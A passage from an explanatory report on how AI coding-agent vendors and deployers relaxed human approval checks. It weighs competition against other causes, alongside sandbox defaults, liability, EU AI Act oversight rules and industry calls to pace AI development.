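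- In July 2026, GitHub added an optional review step for agents that label, assign and close issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks. Changes about which the agent has low or medium confidence can wait for a person. GitHub calls this "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with the right permissions can still make the change directly.
- In August 2026, Google's security agent CodeMender began running commands in a sandbox by default, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).
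- In October 2026, Cursor added an option that makes the agent ask before reading files outside the project.

A sandbox is probably the most useful of these, because it limits the damage without adding a prompt to every action. Willison (2026) asked for one as the default on the day Anthropic launched auto mode. That morning, attackers had compromised LiteLLM, a widely used software package. Willison pointed out that auto mode's default rules allowed an agent to install a project's listed packages, so it would not have stopped such an attack. Incidents like this give vendors a reason to tighten their defaults, but none of the four changes above was announced as a response to a particular incident.

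### Liability and law

A vendor is easier to blame for an accident if it removed the approval check than if its customer did. This may help explain why vendors offer unchecked modes but rarely make them the default. VS Code requires users to confirm a warning before they first choose Allow all or Autopilot. Cursor recommends Run Everything to people who "accept the risk and want zero prompts". Such wording makes clear that the user made the choice, though it doesn't settle who would have to pay for an accident.

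The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The people overseeing them must also be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily, a problem similar to approval fatigue.

These duties do not require a person to approve every action. The Act comes closest to that in its rule on identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

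The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act therefore put little direct pressure on vendors in 2026. Even after those dates, an ordinary coding agent usually won't count as high-risk, though an agent that rejects job applicants would.

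### Calls to slow down together

Some people at AI companies say they are in a race. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

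In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

These appeals for rules that also bind competitors are decent evidence that competition puts pressure on AI companies in general, because a company that could slow down alone without falling behind would have less need for such rules. The people making the appeals also have their own interests, since rules can hold back smaller competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

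The appeals are weak evidence about permission prompts, because they concern how quickly companies build more powerful models. Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, while its chief executive asks for rules on building stronger models. If rivals had forced Anthropic to give up prompts it valued, it should welcome a law requiring every vendor to keep them. The simplest explanation is that it didn't consider the prompts much of a loss.

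### How much of the loosening competition explains

| Who acted | What they did | Evidence that rivals were a cause | Better-documented causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Automated the check | Moderate for the timing, weak as the main cause | Users evading prompts; models able to review actions |
| Developers | Offered ways to remove the check | Weak | Users who wanted no prompts |
| Deployers | Automated the check | Weak | Tired engineers; work that runs unattended |
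| Deployers | Removed the check | Very weak | Individual users' impatience; managers' targets |

Competition probably affected how quickly developers automated approval. At least three vendors released similar features within about ten weeks, and Anthropic now advertises its reviewer against OpenAI's. But these companies would have had good reasons to build the feature without competition, and three of the six products in the comparison of defaults still leave most approvals to the user.

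The only evidence that competition led developers to remove checks is that nearly every vendor offers a no-prompt mode, and a vendor without one might lose some customers. In the cases covered here, Antigravity's early settings were the only defaults from a major vendor that let an agent run commands on the user's own files with so little review.

Deployers are harder to assess because few of them explain their decisions in public. Anthropic's customer stories mention fatigue and overnight work but not competitors, though Anthropic selected those stories to sell its product. Competition could also affect deployers indirectly, if a company that fears its competitors orders its engineers to produce more and they turn off whatever slows them down. The software company that doubled its output may be an example, but its reasons for setting the target are unknown.
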